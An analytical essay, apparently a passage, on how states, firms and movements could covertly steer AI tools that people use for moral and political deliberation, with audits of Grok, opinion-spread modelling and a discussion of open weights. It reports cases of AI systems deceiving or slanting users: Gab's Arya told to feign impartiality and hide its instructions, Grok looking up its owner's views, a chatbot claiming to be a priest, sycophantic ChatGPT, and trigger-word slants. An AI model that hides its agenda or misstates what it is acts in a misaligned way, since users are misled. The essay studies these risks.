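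A model's stated opinions did not reliably predict its edits; the correlation between the two was 0.41. The models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked, but tended to slant posts against it when editing. An auditor who only asked for a tool's views would have missed that slant.

This bias appeared without anyone asking for it, but an operator can change it through the system prompt. As the researchers made the political outlook in the system prompt more conservative, the models' bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

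### One line in X's prompt

The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other users' posts. X publishes the feature's prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run it themselves. They gave Grok 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. They ran each post five times, and Grok returned three short claims per run, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model sorted the claims by the side they favoured.

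For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts opposing abortion, most agreed and 4% opposed. After allowing for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a post opposing abortion than one supporting abortion rights. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from 9 to 38 points.

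The prompt contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers removed each in turn. The slant depended on the third, an instruction for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". The researchers found no statistically significant bias without this guideline, and adding it to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points.

The quoted part of the guideline doesn't mention abortion. X may have wanted a contrarian tone and got a slant on abortion as a side effect, in which case this is not capture. Still, one sentence created the slant, and readers could not have told from it which side of the abortion debate would benefit. Publishing the prompt helped mainly because outsiders could run it with and without each guideline.

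The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, and relies on a model to judge which side each claim favours. It also measured only what Grok wrote, not whether anyone who read the explanations changed their mind about abortion.

### Do small shifts compound?

To study what such slants might do to a whole society, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model. It adapts a standard model of social influence by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which other researchers have tested against experiments and real data. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, people form a new opinion by averaging the one they started with and the opinions they see around them:

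new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen

The number λ measures stubbornness. Someone with λ = 1 never changes, while someone with λ close to 0 almost entirely follows other people.

The AI sits between people and alters the opinions they see. In the simplest version, it pulls each opinion toward a neutral point, ν:

opinion seen = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI has no influence when m is 1, and its influence grows as m gets smaller. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

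Suppose the question is whether assisted dying should be legal. The average opinion is 0.45, slightly against, and would stay there without the AI. Let stubbornness be 0.3, m be 0.8 and the AI's neutral point be 0.8. The AI's one-off bias, meaning how far it shifts the average opinion people see before they start influencing one another, is

(1 − m) × (ν − average opinion) = 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.07

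In the first round, people see an average opinion of 0.52 instead of 0.45, and their own average rises to about 0.50. In the next round, the AI slants these new opinions as well, and the average rises to about 0.53. It keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps. If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone gives out as much influence as they receive, the final shift is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias = 0.7 / 0.44 × 0.07 ≈ 0.11

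The average ends at about 0.56, so a society that leaned slightly against assisted dying now leans slightly in favour.

The bias grew by a factor of about 1.6 because people passed it on. Under the formula, the bias grows only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which in this example means stubbornness below about 0.44. If stubbornness were 0.5, the same bias of 0.07 would produce a final shift of only about 0.06.

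The researchers also ran simulations on a real map of Twitter connections, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million links. They gave the simulated users invented starting opinions and assumed that some of them always let Gemma edit their posts. The simulated edits had the slants measured in the editing experiment. With 60% of users doing this, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

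The slants in the edited posts and in Grok's claims were measured in text, but the spread of opinion through the network was simulated, so no real person's opinion changed. The simulation assumes that people treat an edited post as their friend's real opinion, that those who use the AI use it every time, and that nothing outside the network influences anyone. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that connecting the model to actual opinions would require a large study on a real platform.

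### Weak persuasion and strong amplification

A network can multiply a bias by 8.9, but that multiplier applies to a slant in what people read, not to the 1 point by which covert steering moved them. It is therefore wrong to multiply the two figures and conclude that a controller could move a society by almost 9 points. A slant gets amplified only if people change their minds easily, and in the covert experiment, people hardly changed them at all.

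Suppose, in the simple version of the model, that the covert chatbot slanted what its users read by the same 0.07 and that one round stands for the whole eight weeks. For people to move by only 0.01, their stubbornness would have to be about 0.86, far higher than the 0.3 in the example. The multiplier would then be about 0.16 and the final shift about 0.011, so the network would add almost nothing to the original shift of 1 point (0.01).

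This comparison is rough and might be too reassuring for two reasons. People may be less guarded when they read a friend's post than when a chatbot argues with them, and they have no reason to suspect that an AI made the friend sound more certain. Stubbornness also varies by setting. People who sit down to deliberate have usually agreed to consider changing their minds, and the views of those who used the Habermas Machine moved noticeably closer together within about 15 minutes. A slanted tool mediating such a discussion would reach people when they were paying the most attention to one another's views.

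Even without amplification, a 1-point shift can decide a close vote. Opponents could try to win the lost voters back, but if the steering was well hidden, they might not know about it.

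## Why states, firms and movements would steer these tools

A controller has reason to steer a tool's users when the expected gain exceeds the cost of steering plus the expected loss from exposure. In symbols, steering pays when

G > C + q × L

where G is the expected gain, C is the cost of making the change, q is the chance that somebody exposes it, and L is what the controller would then lose.

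Suppose a chain of care homes offers a tool for families who are deciding how to look after an ageing parent. Steering families as hard as possible would earn the chain an expected extra €4 million. The change would cost €50,000 and carry a 40% chance of a scandal costing €20 million. The expected loss from exposure would be €8 million, so steering this hard would lose money on average. Steering a quarter as hard would earn €1 million. If slight steering is much harder to spot, the chance of exposure might fall to 2.5% and the expected loss to €500,000. After the €50,000 cost of the change, the chain would have an expected gain of €450,000.

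I made these numbers up, but they illustrate a general problem. A penalty large enough to stop blatant steering can leave slight steering profitable.

Steering these tools often takes very little effort, since it may require only a new paragraph in the system prompt. The actors differ mainly in what they stand to gain, how likely they are to be caught and what would happen to them if they were. Some controllers will refuse to steer whatever the gain because they think it is wrong, and some will steer even when it is against their interests because they underestimate the risk.

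### States: consent and legitimacy

Governments need people to obey laws they may dislike, and people obey more readily when they think the laws are right. A deliberation tool could also give a policy legitimacy. If a ministry's tool leads a citizens' assembly to the ministry's own view of assisted dying, the ministry can say that ordinary people reached that view themselves after careful thought, which it could not claim after an advertising campaign.

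China's government directly regulates the values expressed in AI output. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there.

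Technical standards set out procedures for applying this principle. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national safety standard for generative AI, took effect in November 2025. A draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of the core values as the first risk. It also sets requirements for the keyword lists and classifiers that developers use to find such material.

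A 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard required developers to keep at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and its heroes. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. So a developer could not comply by making a model that avoided politics altogether.

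The Chinese government's intention is clear because it published its safety standards for generative AI. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) attributes them to leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The government risks little from exposure, since it announces the policy itself and controls the newspapers that might object.

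Whether this is capture depends on the user. Someone who knows the rules and approves of them has arguably accepted the steering. But a student who asks a chatbot whether it is ever right to disobey the state cannot see which answers the developer has ruled out, and may well object if they find out. Commercial pressure seems to be the main restraint. In a note on the safety standard, CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

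### The US order on "woke" AI

The US government has mostly used its power as a customer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

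A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, set out the details in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 11, 2026. Agencies must at least obtain a vendor's usage policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. The memo expires after two years unless the director extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) was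 among the agencies that put it into effect.

Trump's order on "woke" AI in government can be read as protection against capture, because an agency that demands the system prompt and the bias tests is asking for the evidence an investigator would need. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the FTC, defends the order along these lines in AP's report in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025). He says the order prohibits an ideological agenda only if it is hidden, and calls it "pretty light touch".

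Others see the order as pressure on companies to slant their models toward the government's views. Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, told AP that the order uses federal contracts as leverage and encourages companies to censor themselves to keep receiving federal money. On the day of the signing, Senator Ed Markey made a similar complaint in a letter to Google's chief executive, calling the order unconstitutional (Markey, 2025). According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump also encouraged all American companies, not only federal contractors, to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

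I find the first reading convincing on the disclosure rules and the second on the order's choice of examples. The only ideology the order names as a threat is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor that wants to keep its contract will therefore look hardest for left-leaning slants in its model, and will have less reason to worry if the model leans right on inheritance tax.

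A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, makes the second reading more plausible. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the ban on encoding ideological judgements but omits the exception for judgements that users can readily see. Chilson's defence relied on that exception. The clause would also let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" on benchmarks it need not reveal. A company that cannot see the benchmarks has to guess what the government wants, and the government's political views are the best clue it has.

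GSA later revised the draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version keeps the unbiased AI principles but exempts models embedded in common commercial products. A coalition including the privacy group EPIC (2026) welcomed other improvements but asked GSA to drop the principles, which it called ill-defined.

The government intends to influence the ideological behaviour of the models it buys, and people disagree about whether this removes a slant or adds one. Secreto and Markey spoke within days of the order's signing, so they were predicting self-censorship, not reporting it. The order and its aim are public, so capture would come later, if a company adjusted its model to please the government without telling users.

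### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC's July 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception goes further because it covers companies that sell to the public. It followed from a second executive order, issued in December 2025, which told the agency to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

In its proposed policy statement, the FTC holds that consumers have "no basis to believe" that AI systems serve undisclosed ideological objectives, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The FTC's theory applies even to a company trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's, that makes it liable for discriminatory outcomes. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the FTC generally excludes "hallucinations", the false statements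 that models produce because of technical limits. The think tank FDD also treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC in joint comments to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no model has an unaltered state to which a developer could return it, since making a pretrained model useful means choosing which answers to reward. They also object that the FTC's examples treat one side of a political debate as suspect. These examples include a developer who alters facts to correct "historical injustices" and a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. The groups compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer.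 They warn that a later commission could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or climate science.

The groups are right that there is no neutral baseline, but investigators can identify capture without one. If they find an instruction to make users more favourable to the ministry, they don't need to know what a perfectly neutral tool would have produced. The objection is stronger against letting the government judge, because officials who decide which purposes count as ideological will find it easy to overlook the ones they share.

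The FTC's theory would also apply to some of what critics fear from the government. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC lists changing outputs in response to political pressure as an example of conduct that could raise concerns. A company that secretly softened its model's treatment of systemic racism to protect a federal contract would fit that example well. This FTC seems very unlikely to bring such a case, but a later one might.

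American governments face restraints that China's does not. Courts can strike down rules that punish a viewpoint, and Congress can cut an agency's powers, as it did after the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on advertising sugary food to children (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026). Reporters can also embarrass an administration, as they did over America.gov's answers about the 2020 election.

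### Firms: revenue and regulation

A company that runs a deliberation tool can make money from what its users decide. The care-home chain is one example, and a company running a general-purpose chatbot could have thousands of such interests if it sold advertising. Someone wondering what they owe an ageing parent is a promising customer for care homes, home nursing and stairlifts, and each of these businesses would benefit from a different conclusion.

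OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence what ChatGPT says. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would not carry advertisements. The worry is that a company that depends on advertisers will be tempted to gradually weaken the separation between advertisements and answers, though a labelled advertisement next to an honest answer is not itself capture.

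*GenAI Advertising*, a 2024 experiment, suggests why hidden steering would be tempting. Tang and colleagues gave 179 people chatbots that had no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones woven into the answers. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the unlabelled answers more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and less trustworthy. Whoever controls a chatbot can therefore benefit from hidden steering, since users like the product until somebody tells them about it. The advertisements were for ordinary consumer goods, so the experiment did not involve anyone's moral views.

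Governments also worry about commercial influence on the AI systems they buy. GSA's draft clause would let the government ask contractors about known biases in their systems, including any that come from advertising or endorsements.

AI companies have a stake in regulation too. A small shift in public opinion against making AI developers pay for the harm their products do might be worth more to a company than any advertisement. People already ask chatbots about this, and the company that could be liable writes the chatbot's instructions.

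Some evidence suggests that models favour their makers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr and colleagues ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models. The models tended to pair positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with competitors'. This preference disappeared when the researchers used a programming interface, where the models often had no clear indication of which model they were. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured the other model's company.

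This last result makes deliberate favouritism an unlikely explanation. A company that had trained its model to praise it would probably not want the model to praise a rival whenever it was wrong about its own name. More likely, the models learned from human writing that people speak well of themselves and their employers.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

Some owners want influence more than money. Four episodes in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, show how easily a few instructions can change a chatbot's behavior, and how hard it is to establish what the people responsible intended.

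| 2025 | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee added it without approval |
| May | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt |
| Early July | Grok praised Hitler, days after xAI told it not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | An update brought in outdated instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts |
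| Mid-July | The new Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some contested questions | The model inferred that it should align itself with its company |

The February instruction looks most like capture. It was hidden and clearly deliberate, it protected the owner and a political ally from criticism, and it angered many users when they found it. But xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and the company removed the line. If his account is true, one employee, rather than the company, tried to steer Grok's users.

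xAI's own statement about May comes close to conceding deliberate steering by someone, since it described a change that directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". It did not name the person. The topic was one on which Musk had posted repeatedly, which is suggestive but doesn't show that Musk asked for the change. xAI promised closer review of prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts, which later allowed outsiders to trace a slant on abortion to a single guideline.

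The results of the July episodes seem to have gone beyond what anyone wanted, since few companies would choose to have their product praise Hitler. xAI may not have told Grok 4 to look up Musk's views, because a model that can identify its maker and search the web could start doing so without being told. Even so, a user who asked about abortion would have received an answer tilted toward the owner's opinion.

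The clearest evidence of intent comes from Musk's own posts. In June 2025, after Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence in recent years, Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In July, as The New York Times reported, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, a long-standing concern of Musk's.

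Grok's owner, Elon Musk, changed the chatbot's answer to a question of values to suit his own views. This is a hard case because he announced the change to an enormous audience. Users who follow Musk and kept using Grok have arguably accepted it, but someone who taps a button on X to have a post explained, and has never read Musk's complaints, has not.

These episodes came to light quickly, mostly because the changes were clumsy. People noticed when a chatbot brought up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but they would not have noticed if it had given Musk's favourite arguments slightly more space. The known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to how often careful steering happens.

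Exposure may harm a firm less than one might hope. AP notes that xAI announced a US defence contract worth up to $200 million days after Grok's posts about Hitler.

### What holds firms back

Most AI companies have more to lose from slanting their models' answers. They sell the same model to hospitals, banks and governments, and to people of every religion and party. A reputation for bias would drive away some of these customers, whichever side it favored. Rivals would gladly publicize the bias, and employees who disapproved could leak evidence of it.

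Several companies have made public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda. It counts selective emphasis and omitted viewpoints as steering, so the ban covers much of what a controller can do without lying. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in how Claude informs or advises people, except that Claude should consider the harm its own behaviour could do to the company.

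Companies also publish test results. In November 2025 Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic published a test on which its own model did not score highest, which is mildly reassuring. But it also designed the test and used a Claude model as the main grader. And a model that treats American liberals and conservatives alike may still be unfair on assisted dying or the treatment of animals.

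A test that asks for matching essays from the left and the right may not detect what a model does when someone asks for its view. Grok 4 scored within a point of the top on such a test, even though it had been looking up its owner's opinions a few months earlier.

The commercial value of trust gives a company a strong reason not to get caught steering its users, but it protects them only against steering they might notice. This incentive is weaker for some companies. A start-up running out of money has little future reputation to protect, and a company whose customers cannot easily leave loses little by annoying them.

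### Movements: converts and members

Churches, parties and campaigns benefit when people join and stay. Many now have their own chatbots, and most are open about it. Magisterium AI, for example, uses Catholic documents to answer questions, which is what its users want.

An openly labelled tool can still be incompetent. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched "Father Justin", an AI character dressed as a priest. The group removed its clerical title within days because the chatbot had, without anyone intending it, told users it was a real priest and offered to hear confession. The speed of the correction shows how much a movement can fear its own members, many of whom knew the doctrine well enough to correct the chatbot.

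In 2024, users of the right-wing social network Gab got its chatbot Arya to print its instructions. These told Arya to be "unbiased and impartial", but also to believe that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged, and never to reveal any of this. Gab wrote the instructions, so the steering was deliberate. Gab's regular users knew its politics and might not have minded, but someone who believed the claim of impartiality would have.

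Movements may gain even more from keeping members than from finding new ones. Forethought points out that cults often make members live together and cut off friends and relatives who question the group, and that Scientology presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. A chatbot could help insulate members from criticism more gently. A member who confided a doubt to it would get a patient, well-informed reply that made the doubt seem ordinary and the critics seem spiteful, and might never mention the doubt to anyone outside the group.

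Forethought adds that the worse a distortion gets, the harder it is to find people willing to help with it. If software replaced most of those helpers, a small sect could give each member a constant companion, which previously only a large and disciplined organization could do.

Small movements usually lack the money to train a large model, so they have to write prompts for someone else's or try to take over a community project. They could also reach the public through a general-purpose model if enough of the people who build it shared their outlook. Those staff wouldn't need to conspire, because they would already agree on what the guidelines should say, which answers to use as good examples and which complaints are serious.

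Conservatives in Silicon Valley believe firms have deliberately steered their AI tools. They often cite an image generator that Google released in February 2024, which produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers as Black, Asian and Native American men. The investor Marc Andreessen, who advised Trump, called this "100% intentional" and the work of teams who write their policies into the system, according to AP. Google said it had overcompensated for image generators' tendency to favour lighter-skinned people. Michigan Public (2025) reports that AI scholars see no proof that anyone intentionally designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers.

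Andreessen and Google may disagree less than they seem to. Google says its staff deliberately adjusted the system to show a wider range of people, but did not intend it to misrepresent the Founding Fathers. They were trying to correct an error, and users learned about the adjustment only when it went wrong.

### Why sincere people may steer more

The incentive condition suggests that a controller who believes in the cause will not behave better than a cynic. A cynical official who steers people toward assisted dying benefits from lower spending on long-term care. A sincere official gets the same benefit and also believes the steering spares thousands of people a terrible death, and so will accept a greater risk of exposure. The sincere official may even expect people to be grateful when the truth comes out.

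Sincere people are also less likely to recognize that they are steering. Suppose a developer is convinced that animals matter far more than most people think. The model learned from text written mostly by people who eat meat, so it treats eating meat as normal. The developer adds training examples that give more weight to animal suffering, and thinks of this as removing a bias. That description is honest, because the bias in the text is real. But a farmer could say the same about adding examples that give more weight to rural livelihoods.

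In the political argument over AI, both sides describe their own changes to models as repairs. Trump's order presents DEI as an ideology that developers have added to models and that agencies should keep out. Many of the people it criticizes thought they were removing bias. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told AP that there is no such thing as woke AI, only AI that discriminates and AI that works for everyone. Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who helped draft the order, said he had helped to identify "DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems".

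Sincerity can also deter people from steering these tools. Many moral and religious traditions condemn winning people over by trickery, and a believer who wants real converts gains nothing from people who were manoeuvred into agreeing. Sincere people may also be easier to catch, since they see less reason to hide what they do. But I worry most about those who think the stakes are enormous and the public is unlikely to reach the right view unaided, because they have the strongest reason to override their scruples.

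A controller trying to tell a repair from an intrusion could ask whether they would be happy to publish the change with their reason for it, and whether they would accept the same kind of repair from a competent opponent. The developer who added the examples about animals may well be happy to publish that change and the reason for it, but unwilling to accept a similar one from an opponent.

### Capture without a plot

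Capture can happen without anyone planning it. Forethought describes two ways an organization could end up distorting what people believe. One is motivated reasoning, in which people find good arguments for whatever suits them. The other is training, where a company might reward a model for something like raising the company's profits without thinking about how this affects the model's honesty.

The care-home chain could steer families towards care homes through ordinary product testing. Every week, its staff try two versions of the tool on different families and keep the one that brings in more money. One week the winning version asks about the carer's own health a little earlier. Another week it describes life in a home more vividly. If each winning version raises the share of families who choose a home by a fifth of a percentage point, the share rises by ten points in 50 weeks. An investigator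 who searched the company's emails for an instruction to favour care homes would find nothing, because nobody wrote one.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI wanted satisfied users, and ratings are a less crude signal than profit, but training on them still taught the model to agree with users because agreement was an easy way to get good ratings. The model moved people toward whatever they already thought, regardless of OpenAI's own opinions.

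In the first months, the chain's staff are trying to raise revenue and do not know that the tool's advice is changing, so this is not yet capture. It becomes capture once somebody notices that far more families now choose a home and the company leaves the tool unchanged because business is good.

Companies can also deliberately avoid finding out what their tests are doing. If the chain's managers suspect the effect and tell their analysts to stop tracking what families decide, they have still chosen to keep the benefit. I would count this as capture, because otherwise a controller could escape the definition by collecting less data.

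Steering can be deliberate even when it comes from motivated reasoning. A manager who changes the tool to favour care homes, sincerely believing that most families wait too long, is mistaken about the motive but still knows which way families will move and wants them to move that way. Despite the manager's sincerity, this deliberate steering is capture if the families haven't accepted it and would object.

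The FTC's proposal might cover even the earliest stage, because a chain that trains its tool to maximize revenue has given it an undisclosed objective from the first week, whether or not the chain knows where the training will lead. This is probably the more useful rule for the families, because an investigator can find out what a company trained its tool to maximize much more easily than what its managers understood.

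## Whether open and decentralized tools prevent capture

Someone who fears capture may prefer a tool that is open, decentralized or both. A tool is open if outsiders can inspect and copy it, and decentralized if no single party can change it for everyone. Either property can exist without the other. Suppose a health ministry publishes the system prompt and weights of its tool for thinking about assisted dying, but citizens all use the copy on the ministry's website. That tool is open, but one official can change it for every citizen. Or suppose ten dioceses share a chatbot whose instructions change only when seven of their bishops agree. If the bishops keep the instructions secret, the chatbot is decentralized but closed.

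Steering moral deliberation is riskier when the tools are open, because outsiders are more likely to notice it. Decentralization also makes it harder, since a would-be controller first has to win over or outmanoeuvre other people.

### What each kind of openness reveals

System prompts are the easiest thing to inspect because companies write them in ordinary language. Because X published its prompt, researchers could trace a slant on abortion to one guideline. But a prompt may refer to something its readers cannot see. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias, reprints the prompt that xAI deployed for Grok 4. In it, xAI tells Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values", but the prompt doesn't state those values, which come from training. The study uses this prompt as its neutral baseline. That is a sensible way to measure the effect of a different prompt,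 but the comparison would miss any slant xAI had trained into Grok, because the slant would be part of the baseline.

Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and that the company adds nothing to it for particular users. They can partly check this by running the published prompt themselves and comparing the answers with those from the live product.

Some companies publish program code as well. For *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), researchers had Claude models trace definitions through the many files X has released, then checked every claim themselves against one fixed version of the code. AI makes this kind of audit much less work. But it may soon reveal less, because Elon Musk has said a lightweight version of Grok will replace X's recommendation algorithm, and people cannot read a model line by line as they can code. The audit also lists a post in which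 Musk invited users to supply "divisive facts" for training Grok, which nobody could have learned from the code.

When a company publishes a value document, auditors can test whether its model follows it. If the document says the model should present both sides of contested moral questions, and the model never mentions the pressure relatives may put on the dying, the company cannot dismiss the omission as a matter of taste. But the document doesn't show how the company's staff interpreted it. The model learned what "both sides" means from example answers that someone chose, and companies usually keep those examples private.

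Open weights allow much more thorough testing. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. So an auditor can give it the same dilemma 10,000 times without the controller knowing, and keep old versions for comparison.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) illustrates what auditors lose without open weights. It compares Grok 3's answers about abortion in February 2026 with Grok 4.3's in July. Grok 3 took a position in no more than 8% of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Grok 4.3 also no longer adapted its position to liberal users, though it still adapted to conservative ones. The data show that Grok changed but not why, and nobody outside xAI can now question Grok 3. If its weights were open, researchers could still put new questions to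 it.

Weights alone would still not explain the change, because what a model has learned lies in the combined effect of billions of numbers, not in a readable instruction such as "favour conservatives". A controller could even train a model to slant its answers only when certain words come up, such as the name of a local hospital, and auditors who never used those words would not detect the slant.

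Open training data can help explain where a slant came from. Waight and colleagues could search CulturaX for the Chinese state's wording because CulturaX is public. For commercial models, they had only indirect evidence from the answers. But nobody can read a whole training set, and finding a document in it doesn't show what effect the document had. A release of web text would also leave out the later training, in which people rate answers and the model acquires much of its manner. To confirm that the published data produced the model, an outsider would have to repeat the training, which very few organizations could afford for a large model.

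None of this material records anyone's intentions. Deliberation tools could keep a public history of who made each change and why, as open-source software projects commonly do. A dishonest controller could enter false reasons, but a false reason with a name and date attached is easier to investigate than an unannounced change.

### Leaving with a copy

Open weights also let users download a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can no longer change it. If a government later pressed the developer to soften the model's answers about civil disobedience, the downloaded copies would still give the original answers.

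Few people can run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per parameter, it needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory, almost 90 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. Most people would therefore either run a much smaller model or use a copy hosted by another company. That company writes the system prompt and can change it, so its customers would still be using a model that someone else controls.

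Anyone can also alter an open model and pass it on. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can adapt the models to their needs and can also strip out the safeguards. Even if the health ministry's open tool is fair, a campaign group could copy it, train the copy on a few thousand slanted answers and offer it as a faster version of the same tool. This may not take much work, since Waight and colleagues needed only 6,400 articles to slant an open model's answers about China.

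A careful user can detect any alteration to a file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the ministry published. This does not help people who reach the tool through a website. A changed fingerprint also does not show whether someone has slanted the copy or made a useful change, such as improving it for Welsh speakers.

### How far open models trail, and who pays for them

People are more likely to use an open tool if it is nearly as good as the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long open models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, the newest version of Kimi, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

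Other estimates vary with what the researchers measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Its *Open-weight models* lists gaps on narrower skills, including six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that public test questions end up in training data, which raises scores without improving the model.

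None of these tests measures how well a model helps someone think about a moral question. If open models also trail closed ones by about four months at this, today's best open model advises people on moral questions as well as the best closed model did in the summer. People were already consulting closed models about their parents and their marriages long before then.

The gap between open and closed tools can still draw users back to closed ones, because most people don't choose an assistant for its moral advice. A woman who needs the best available model for her job will probably ask the same model whether to move her mother into a care home. It may already have her mother's medical letters and her own calendar. An open tool would have to be useful enough for her to go to it separately when she needs advice.

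This pull may be getting weaker. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming and office tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They contrast this with DeepSeek's R1, an open model that drew wide attention in January 2025 but that, in their view, nobody used for valuable work. The Chinese models are also drastically cheaper to use, according to a Mozilla report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

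Volunteers cannot pay to train models of this size, so open models depend on companies that have their own reasons to give them away. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains Moonshot's reason. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so it could reach many more users than Moonshot could serve. A company with this motive may stop releasing weights once it has enough computers. Users would keep their old copies, but those copies would fall further behind the best closed models every month.

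Whoever pays for a model also shapes it. If a Chinese company releases a model's weights abroad, they may carry the effects of China's rule on "core socialist values". A British council that built a consultation tool on such a model could train out some of those effects, but only if its staff thought to look for them.

### Sharing control of a tool

One way to decentralize a tool is to give each user their own. A user-owned agent is an AI assistant that takes its standing instructions from the user, keeps its memory where only the user can reach it, and changes only when the user agrees. The user is its only controller if nobody else can change it. Forethought's proposed reflection coach would meet part of this definition by keeping its psychological map encrypted on the user's device.

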